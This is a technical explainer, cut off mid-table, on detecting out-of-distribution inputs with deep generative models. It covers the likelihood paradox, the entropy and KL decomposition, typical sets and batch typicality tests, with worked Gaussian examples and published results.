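# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the entropy of a batch when the inputs arrive unsorted

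## Likelihood, entropy and the problem of unsorted inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether the inputs to a machine-learning system come from the distribution that produced its training data (in-distribution) or from a different one. It is needed because a classifier that is accurate on familiar inputs can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones. One proposal, which dates back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994, is to fit a density model to the training inputs and withhold predictions wherever the density is low. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that represent a whole data distribution, seemed well suited to this.

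In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On average, the model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images, including those it was trained on. The same happened when a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) was tested on MNIST (handwritten digits). The figures below are in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

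| Glow trained on | Training images | Held-out images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between held-out photographs and house numbers comes to about 2,289 nats per image (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). In the histograms, the whole SVHN distribution is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few unusual images do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect in two other kinds of model, and in Glow models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

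This is the likelihood paradox, and it persists in models developed since 2018. Measuring it requires a few terms. A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags the scores above a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an in-distribution input, and its power is the probability that it flags an OOD input. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

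Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained a residual flow, a later design than Glow, on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood as the anomaly score. Against SVHN the AUROC was 0.0256. Flipping the score would raise this to 0.97, but with the two datasets swapped, the unflipped score reaches 0.9967 and flipping would lower it to about 0.003. Flipping therefore helps only if the direction of the error is already known. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the paradox in diffusion models as well, and stressed that, more oddly, the models never generate the OOD images to which they give such high likelihoods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds the Diffusion Transformer to the list of generative models that can fail badly at OOD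 detection.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The three kinds of model in the 2018 experiments arrive at a likelihood differently. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible map $f$ from images to vectors with a simple density $p_Z$ (usually Gaussian), and the change-of-variables formula gives the exact likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

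An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, also gives an exact likelihood, which it computes by multiplying the probabilities of each pixel given the pixels before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a vector of hidden variables and typically gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. Generative adversarial networks have no tractable likelihood, so the methods below cannot use them.

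Write $P$ for the in-distribution, $Q$ for an out-distribution and $p_\theta$ for the density of the model $P_\theta$, which training has fitted to $P$. The surprisal of an input is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, here in nats. The entropy $H[P]$ is the average surprisal of draws from $P$ when $P$'s own density does the scoring. When the model scores draws from $Q$ instead, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

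$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H[Q].$$

The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log q(x) - \log p_\theta(x)]$, is the average extra surprisal from scoring draws from $Q$ with $p_\theta$ instead of $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The standard identity $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H[P] + \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\theta)$ explains why maximum-likelihood training works. Since $H[P]$ does not depend on the model, lowering the average surprisal of data from $P$ lowers the divergence by the same amount.

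The same identity shows why likelihoods can mislead OOD detection, a point Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) emphasized in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. The KL divergence measures how foreign $Q$ is to the model, but a likelihood evaluation gives only the sum of that divergence and the entropy of $Q$. From the figures in the table, the cross-entropy under Glow is about 5,087 nats for SVHN and about 7,376 nats for held-out CIFAR-10. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the entropy of SVHN is at most about 5,087 nats. We cannot tell from the likelihoods alone how much of that figure is entropy and how much is misfit.

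### The typical set

For continuous data, $p_\theta(x)$ is a density, which must be integrated over a region to give a probability. A region of high density can therefore have low probability if it is small. Something similar happens with discrete data. When a coin biased towards heads is flipped many times, all heads is the most likely single sequence, but it is still very unlikely to occur.

If a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 is tossed 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they come up 13% of the time. Surprisal shows that 100 heads is unusual, because it averages 0.105 nats per toss for that sequence, while the coin's entropy is 0.325 nats.

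The typical set collects the sequences whose average surprisal is about right. For a density $p$, a length $N$ and a small margin $\epsilon$, it contains every sequence $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of independent draws with

$$H[p] - \epsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) \;\le\; H[p] + \epsilon.$$

The average in the middle converges to $H[p]$ as $N$ grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property, which is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. For large enough $N$, a sequence of draws from $p$ therefore lands in the typical set with probability greater than $1-\epsilon$. If the margin is small, the all-heads sequence stays outside the set, however long it is.

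Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that something similar lies behind the paradox, and used a Gaussian to build the intuition. It is worth working through at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $d = 3{,}072$, with independent coordinates of mean zero and unit variance. The surprisal of a point $x$ is

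$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}.$$

At the mode, $x = 0$, the surprisal is just its constant term, about 2,823 nats. For a random draw, $\|x\|^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so the surprisal has mean $2{,}823 + 1{,}536 \approx 4{,}359$ nats, which is the entropy, and standard deviation $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 39$ nats. The surprisal at the mode, the point of highest density, is therefore 1,536 nats below the entropy, or about 39 standard deviations.

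Geometrically, a single point is typical when $\tfrac12\left|d - \|x\|^2\right| \le \epsilon$, which describes a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$ around the mode. The shell lies near this radius because density falls with the radius $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$ while the surface area grows as $r^{d-1}$, and their product peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$. (The definition calls for a long sequence, but one point suffices here because its 3,072 coordinates are independent draws.) If the mean is a plain grey image, that image is the most likely one under the model, yet samples will practically never look like it. A detector that flags only high surprisal accepts the grey image, while one that measures distance from the entropy in either direction rejects it.

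Similarly, the image model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they had tried, but the model never generates all-black images.

The parallel is limited because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other, so nothing guarantees a thin shell. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note that the concentration results they know of cover log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes, and that many practical distributions are neither. Their measurements support this concern. With an autoregressive model of CIFAR-10, they scored single images by how far their likelihood was from the usual value in either direction, instead of by low likelihood alone. This raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69, a real gain but far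 less than a separation of 39 standard deviations would give. Against CelebA faces, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77.

### Averaging over a batch

If a batch of $M$ images is drawn independently from one source, the equipartition property applies to the sequence of images, even if the pixels within each image are dependent. The average surprisal approaches the cross-entropy of the source as $M$ grows. If a single image's surprisal has standard deviation $s$, the batch average has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{M}$.

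Suppose an OOD source shifts the mean surprisal by one standard deviation without changing the spread. On normal approximations, a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a power of 17% for a single image, 89% for ten and 99.9% for twenty-five. Power rises because averaging reduces the noise, by a factor of five for twenty-five images, while the shift stays the same.

Detection climbs just as steeply with batch size in real models. Nalisnick and colleagues built a typicality test on this average, which a later section examines in detail. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at $M = 2$ and 100% at $M = 10$, with false alarms at 1%. Since it flagged fewer than half of the SVHN pairs, its threshold must be wider than the mean gap in surprisal between the two datasets. If that gap was near the 2,289 nats of the 2018 experiment and the averages are roughly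 normal, the surprisal of single CIFAR-10 images must have a standard deviation above 1,200 nats, against 39 for the Gaussian example. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests why single images are so hard to judge and why even a small batch helps so much.

Averaging only removes noise. If $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) + H[Q]$ equals the average surprisal of in-distribution data, the expected batch average matches the in-distribution value at every $M$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise this possibility as an objection to typicality itself.

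### Pure batches, unsorted streams and two questions

The argument for averaging assumed that the $M$ inputs come from the same distribution. We call such a batch pure, and a verdict on a pure batch applies to every input in it. Pure batches are easy to produce in benchmarks because the experimenter knows which file each image came from.

A deployed system receives an unsorted stream of inputs with no labels to show which are OOD, so any batch cut from the stream may be mixed. Mixed batches are normal even when OOD inputs are fairly rare. If the OOD fraction $\pi$ is 10% and inputs arrive independently, a batch of 10 contains no OOD inputs 35% of the time, and a batch of 25 only 7% of the time. A batch that is entirely OOD practically never occurs. The stream produces batches like those in the benchmarks only if OOD inputs arrive in long runs, as they might when a camera breaks.

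Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) wrote in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the main limitation of batch methods is the assumption that a batch is all in-distribution or all OOD, which is unrealistic for most practical applications. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) still use the single-source set-up in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They take a test batch of independent draws from one unknown distribution $Q$ and test $P = Q$ against $P \neq Q$.

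Strictly, that formulation still holds for a mixed stream. If each input is OOD with probability $\pi$, the inputs are independent draws from the blend $(1-\pi)P + \pi Q$, which differs from $P$, so a test should reject the batch. But the mean surprisal shifts by only $\pi$ times as much as it would in a batch drawn entirely from $Q$, and a later section works out the consequences. Rejecting the batch also no longer implies that each input in it is OOD.

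It helps, then, to keep two questions apart:

- The batch question: does this batch contain OOD data?
- The input question: which inputs are OOD?

On a pure batch, answering either question also answers the other. But if a batch of 50 contains 5 house numbers and 45 photographs, a correct "yes" to the batch question leaves the operator to choose between throwing away 45 good inputs and letting 5 bad ones through. That answer may be enough for monitoring, where the aim is to notice that the incoming data have changed and send someone to look, but it is not enough for Bishop's original purpose of refusing a prediction on the particular inputs that the classifier cannot handle.

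Kirichenko and colleagues call detection on batches group anomaly detection and detection on single inputs point anomaly detection, and they regard point detection as more challenging. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say that being able to judge individual inputs is attractive to practitioners. A good detector for single inputs also helps to judge a batch, but its false alarms add up. If its errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per input will flag at least one input in about 40% of batches of 50 that contain no out-of-distribution inputs. The average surprisal of a batch cannot be used to pick out individual out-of-distribution inputs, because it does not show which inputs changed it.

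The distinction between batches and single inputs also matters when reading published results. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 have detected every SVHN batch at $M = 10$ and scored an AUROC of 0.0256 on single SVHN images. These results do not contradict each other, because only the first is about batches. Recent papers tend to state which they mean. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for example, scores single samples and sets an earlier method apart because that method works on groups and does not carry over directly to single samples.

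## Why the likelihood of a single input misleads

The simplest explanation of the likelihood paradox comes from the decomposition in the previous section, in which the average surprisal of data from $Q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H[Q]$. Subtracting this from the matching sum for $P$ gives the average advantage in log-likelihood of OOD data over in-distribution data:

$$\mu = \big(H[P] - H[Q]\big) - \big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)\big).$$

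When $\mu$ is positive, OOD data get the higher likelihood on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this can happen even under a perfect model. If $P_\theta = P$, the last term vanishes, and $\mu$ is positive whenever $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is smaller than the entropy gap $H[P] - H[Q]$.

Suppose $P$ and the model are both the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section, and $Q$ is the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation, roughly a set of low-contrast images. The entropy of $Q$ is 2,129 nats below that of $P$, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 977 nats. Draws from $Q$ therefore have a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher on average than draws from $P$, even though the model matches $P$ exactly. Yet a divergence of 977 nats is so large that anyone who knew both densities would almost never confuse a draw from $Q$ with a draw from $P$.

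A failure on average could still come from a minority of inputs. To rule this out, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem take one OOD input $Y$ and one in-distribution input $X$, and let $Z = \log p_\theta(Y) - \log p_\theta(X)$. Its mean is $\mu$, and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. For $Z$ to be zero or negative it must fall at least $\mu$ below its mean, and Chebyshev's inequality caps the probability of that at $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. So if $\mu > 0$,

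$$\Pr(Z > 0) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

In the Gaussian example, $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, and the bound guarantees that the low-contrast draw has the higher likelihood at least 99.8% of the time. The bound is much weaker for real images. With Glow's gap of 2,289 nats and a standard deviation of at least 1,200 nats for CIFAR-10 images (the rough estimate from the previous section), it guarantees at most 73%. But the Glow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.055 against SVHN, so a random SVHN image has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about 94% of the time.

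The weak point of the entropy explanation is that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies it depends on. They infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN because it looks more complex, and they leave the comparison of the two terms to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Glow's cross-entropies are only upper bounds on the two entropies, so they do not determine the difference between them. A later section covers likelihood ratios, in which $H[Q]$ cancels in expectation, and scores that use an image's intrinsic dimension.

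### Disjoint supports and estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the high likelihoods that real models give to house numbers to estimation error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so the supports of the two distributions (the sets of inputs each can produce) should be disjoint. In that case the true density $p$ is zero on every house number, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite, and no entropy gap can offset it. A perfect model would then separate the datasets perfectly.

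Zhang and colleagues admit that the disjointness assumption cannot be tested. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that with disjoint supports and a perfect model, the average log-likelihood of OOD data would be minus infinity. They accept that poor fit may be part of the cause, since real models do not give this result.

A very small error in the model can make OOD inputs more likely than in-distribution ones. Suppose the in-distribution data $P$ is uniform over a million inputs, the OOD data $Q$ is uniform over ten thousand others, and the model moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second. Each OOD input now has probability $10^{-6}$ and each in-distribution input $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so the OOD inputs rank higher. Yet the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data has only dropped from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99 of every 100 samples from the model are still in-distribution.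 If $Q$ covers only a hundred inputs, a shift of 0.01% is enough. Such a small error would also explain why models never seem to generate the OOD images to which they assign such high likelihood.

The decomposition also applies to this example, where $H[Q]$ of 9.21 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$ of 4.61 nats add up to the surprisal of 13.82 nats. Because $Q$ has low entropy, the model has to misplace only a little of its probability to produce a tie. If $Q$ also covered a million inputs, the model would have to misplace half. Both explanations therefore require OOD data that occupy a small volume, but they differ on whether the true distribution puts any density there.

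Held-out likelihood cannot show whether a model gives out-of-distribution inputs too high a density, because the region those inputs occupy carries so little probability. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST while lowering the likelihood of MNIST. The AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the held-out log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a nearly equally good density that doesn't favor MNIST, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training doesn't find it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this fix does not carry over to other data. A flow they trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA faces low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

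### Objections to the typical set hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues use the name "typical set hypothesis" for the view that house numbers really have high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, but lie in a region with so little total probability that they never appear in samples. On this view, a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set. Wang and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2020, and the review *Machine Learning* (2025) still attributes the failure to typicality, adding that directions of low variance can dominate the likelihood.

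The hypothesis requires the supports to overlap. Zhang and colleagues object that if house numbers can come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, no detector can separate the two datasets without error, even with exact knowledge of $P$. This is correct, but the error can be tiny if the overlap is, so the objection is convincing only to someone who already believes that perfect separation is possible.

Overlap also lets a wrong model detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the right one. A model whose density is proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is the most powerful ranking against that particular $Q$, so it does better than $p$. Zhang and colleagues showed this in practice by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, drawing 40,000 training images from it, and training a smaller Glow on them for 50 epochs. The smaller model fitted worse (3.67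 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

They regard this consequence as implausible, but later work makes it look fairly ordinary. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect OOD inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that detection with a Gaussian mixture improves steadily as a trivial covariance replaces the fitted ones. None of these models is perfect, so the results don't show that supports overlap, but they weaken the argument that a worse model should never be better at OOD detection.

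Zhang and colleagues' last objection is that the choice of set is arbitrary. Replacing one ordinary sequence in the previous section's typical set for the biased coin with the excluded all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, since all heads is the most likely single sequence. Being small and holding nearly all the probability therefore cannot be the reason to prefer the typical set. Its distinguishing property is that its members are nearly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should need that. A defender could answer that using the typical set is a bet that OOD inputs will fall near the peak of the density.

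The benchmark success of typicality scores does not settle whether the typical set has any deeper significance either. If a model wrongly gives some OOD images very high likelihood while its held-out images score much like its training images, the OOD images' scores will lie far from the training average, and a typicality score will catch them.

### Local pixel correlations

Estimation error alone does not explain why the errors favour simple images. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason inside flows built from affine coupling layers, which include Glow. Each such layer hides part of the image, $x_{\text{change}}$, and a network looks at the visible part, $x_{\text{id}}$, to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$:

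$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

The determinant term adds the sum of the scales to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But large scales also inflate the output, which lowers its density under the Gaussian, unless $-t$ is close to the hidden pixels and the bracket is near zero. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the network predicts the hidden pixels well. With a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in most images have similar colours. A network that learned this from images of clothing can predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately, and large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict.

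Kirichenko and colleagues removed the neighbouring pixels by using masks that hide the whole top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the second and third reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, which were not in the flow's training data. The flow could not have inferred one half of an unfamiliar digit from the other, so the first layer must have encoded information about the visible half in the hidden half, where later layers could use it.

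Narrowing the network so that it could not copy its input made the FashionMNIST flow give clothing higher likelihood than digits. A flow trained on CelebA also improved, but it still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihood than faces. This mechanism therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect in these flows. Consistent with this, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 test images has a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the determinant term and only 0.588 with the Gaussian term.

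### Recent tests of the explanations

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose from near 0 to near 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. Loss of recognisable content probably doesn't explain the rise, because earlier work they cite found that collapsing OOD images to a constant colour can make the paradox worse.

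However, entropy makes this result almost unavoidable. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 has an entropy of about 7,376 nats, which equals the average surprisal of held-out CIFAR-10 images in the 2018 experiment. Adding this noise to any set of images produces a distribution with at least that much entropy. Since the KL divergence cannot be negative, no density model could give the noisy images an average surprisal below 7,376 nats. The experiment confirms that entropy can determine the ordering, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap is due to entropy. Kim and Yoon note that their bounds do not control the KL term.

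Lu and colleagues reversed the ordering with weaker noise. They give its variance as 0.0064, but the pixel variance of SVHN rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than two grey levels out of 255. Noise this weak has about 5,876 nats of entropy, which is not enough to guarantee a reversal. The remaining 1,500 nats could come from the images' own entropy or from misfit. The result also counts against a 2018 explanation that attributed SVHN's high likelihood to its low pixel variance. The ordering reversed even though that variance hardly changed and stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

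Lu and colleagues' retraining experiments are harder to reconcile with an explanation that assumes perfect models. They trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most cluttered, and then trained models on a single cluttered image. The table gives the rank correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images and the fully trained model's ranking, at two checkpoints. iGPT is an autoregressive transformer.

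| Model | Trained on the lowest-density 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Except for PixelCNN++ trained on one image, all of these models still rank simple images above complex ones, though they were trained only on complex ones. A good model of a single cluttered picture should not give high density to smooth pictures of something else, so this looks like estimation error. The decomposition still holds, because it is an identity, but it doesn't explain why $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$ stays so small for images unlike anything in the training set. Local correlations could explain this for Glow, whose ranking before any training already has a correlation of 0.48 with the final one. They do not obviously explain it for iGPT, which has no coupling layers and whose correlation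 before training is 0.03. Lu and colleagues saw similar rankings in a diffusion model and in I-JEPA, a network that learns image features, and they call the cause an open problem.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked beyond images and compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.8575, and the paradox was rare. However, their definition of the paradox is strict because it requires most of the other detectors to beat the flow by a clear margin. The flow's AUROC on the yeast dataset was below 0.5, but this did not count because only 7 of the 13 did better, one of them by just 0.0002.

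Kim and colleagues credit the lower dimension of tabular data (mostly under 100 features) and its weaker correlations between features. An older experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues helps to separate these two explanations. They trained flows on 1,792 features that a pretrained classifier extracted from each image, a little over half the number of pixel values. For CelebA against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.9999 on the features and 0.063 on the pixels. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was 0.73 and 0.06. High dimension alone therefore does not produce the paradox, which favours correlated pixels as the explanation.

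### No score works against every alternative

Replacing the likelihood with a better score still leaves some distributions undetected. Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for any score $\phi(x)$ of a single input, even one computed from the true density, there are distributions $Q \neq P$ on which it does no better than guessing. The result requires only that different inputs share a score over some range of scores that $P$ produces.

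The proof builds such a $Q$ by shifting probability among inputs that share a score. For each score, $Q$ gives less probability to a subset of the inputs that $P$ produces sometimes but not always, and more to the rest to compensate. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of $Q$ as of $P$. Power therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and the AUROC is 0.5.

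If the score is $\log p(x)$, inputs with the same score form a level set. For a standard Gaussian in the plane, the level sets are circles around the origin. Zhang and colleagues flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This empties two of the four quadrants, but every point stays on its circle and keeps its likelihood. In the decomposition, the entropy falls by $\ln 2$ and the KL divergence rises from zero to $\ln 2$, so their sum does not change.

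The construction can be much more extreme in 3,072 dimensions. The source can replace every draw $x$ with $\|x\|u$, where $u$ is one fixed direction. It then produces the same picture every time, except that the contrast varies by about 1%, and its surprisals have exactly the same distribution as under $P$. A typicality score also fails, because it depends on $x$ only through the likelihood.

Larger batches do not help a test that uses only the log-likelihoods $\ell(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$ if $\ell$ has the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$. In that case, $M$ independent draws from $Q$ give values $\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_M)$ with the same joint distribution as $M$ independent draws from $P$. Any statistic computed from these values, including their average, spread and full histogram, therefore has the same distribution under both. The test's power equals its false-alarm rate at every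 batch size, even if the batch mixes inputs from $P$ and $Q$ in any proportion.

Two datasets can have the same average likelihood but different distributions of likelihood, in which case a test that uses only the average fails but other tests may work. In practice, CIFAR-10 and CelebA images have fairly similar likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, has an AUROC of 0.529 against CelebA. But when Kim and Yoon used a residual flow and scored images by their distance from the model's entropy, the AUROC was 0.363, so the CelebA faces usually lie closer to the expected likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images do. The two likelihood histograms therefore differ, and a batch test that uses more than the average could exploit the difference. A test that compares the inputs in a batch with each other could detect even more, such as a batch made up of copies of one picture.

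## Testing whether a batch is typical of the model

The simplest batch test uses only the average surprisal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality*, built it directly from the definition of the typical set. The test classifies a batch as in-distribution if its average surprisal is close to the model's entropy, and as OOD otherwise. It needs no OOD examples or retraining, and it works with any model that can compute or closely approximate a likelihood.

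### How the test works

Most of the computation happens before deployment:

1. Compute the surprisal of every training input under the model and take the average, $\hat H$. This is the estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw $K$ batches of $M$ inputs, with replacement, from data held out of training.
3. For each of these batches, compute the distance between its average surprisal and $\hat H$.
4. Set the threshold $\epsilon$ at a high quantile of the $K$ distances, such as the 99th percentile.

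When a new batch $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_M$ arrives, the test computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(\tilde x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

and flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon > \epsilon$. Because of the absolute value, the test flags batches that are too likely as well as batches that are too unlikely. The distances in step 3 shrink as $M$ grows, so each batch size needs its own threshold.

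The entropy of a deep generative model has no closed form, so step 1 has to estimate it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging surprisal over the training data worked better than averaging it over samples drawn from the model. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, the test flagged 78% of SVHN pairs when $\hat H$ came from training data and 29% when it came from model samples. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25 images from NotMNIST (letters in assorted typefaces), the figures were 100% and 0%. Model samples did better in only one setting, MNIST at $M = 2$.

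They attribute this to the models not capturing the data well enough and to surprisals computed from samples being more spread out. They expect better models to close the gap. However, the training average estimates $H[P] + \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\theta)$, which equals the model's entropy only if the model is perfect. This is still the better target for OOD detection, because the aim is to compare a batch with real data, not with the model's own samples.

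The test loses power at every batch size if $\hat H$ is far from the average surprisal of held-out data. Suppose held-out data average 50 nats above $\hat H$. The threshold must then stay near or above 50 nats, so the test misses any OOD source whose mean surprisal is up to 50 nats below $\hat H$, even though that mean may be 100 nats below the held-out average. This offset may have contributed to the NotMNIST result.

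The same problem remains, in a milder form, when $\hat H$ comes from training data. Models overfit, so new in-distribution inputs have slightly higher average surprisal than the training inputs. For the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.078 bits per dimension, or about 166 nats per image. This hardly matters for one image if the standard deviation is 1,200 nats. But the average over a batch of 200 has a standard deviation of only 85 nats, so a test that ignored the gap would flag about 27% of in-distribution batches instead of the intended 1%. Using held-out data in step 2 prevents these false alarms by widening the threshold. However, the wider threshold could also miss an OOD source whose average surprisal is up to about 332 nats below the held-out average, however large the batch.

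Nalisnick and colleagues used $K = 50$ and report that larger values made little difference. Fifty is small for estimating a 1% tail, because the distance for a new in-distribution batch has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest of 50 independent ones. Their measured false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 5%.

The test also treats a batch as in-distribution unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small batch of unfamiliar inputs will often pass. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical applications call for the opposite default, and suggest that auxiliary datasets could make such a test possible.

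### A worked example

Let $P$ and the model both be the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian from the earlier sections, and let $Q$ be the same Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.98 per coordinate, a 2% loss of contrast. A source with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate has a mean surprisal of $2{,}823 + 1{,}536\,\sigma^2$ nats under the model. For $Q$ this is 4,298 nats, about 61 below the model's entropy of 4,359.

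| | One input | Pure batch of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the in-distribution average | 39.2 nats | 12.4 nats |
| Shift under $Q$, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 101 nats | 32 nats |
| Chance of flagging $Q$ | 14% | 99% |

In the decomposition from the earlier sections, the 61 nats come from the entropy of $Q$ being 62.1 nats lower than that of $P$, with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ adding back only 1.2 nats. The test therefore detects this source almost entirely through its lower entropy.

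### Results on images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST. They also trained Glow models on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used 5,000 images from the standard test split to set the threshold and divided another 5,000 into batches for testing. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The table gives the average percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged.

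| Model and training data | OOD data | $M = 2$ | $M = 10$ | $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
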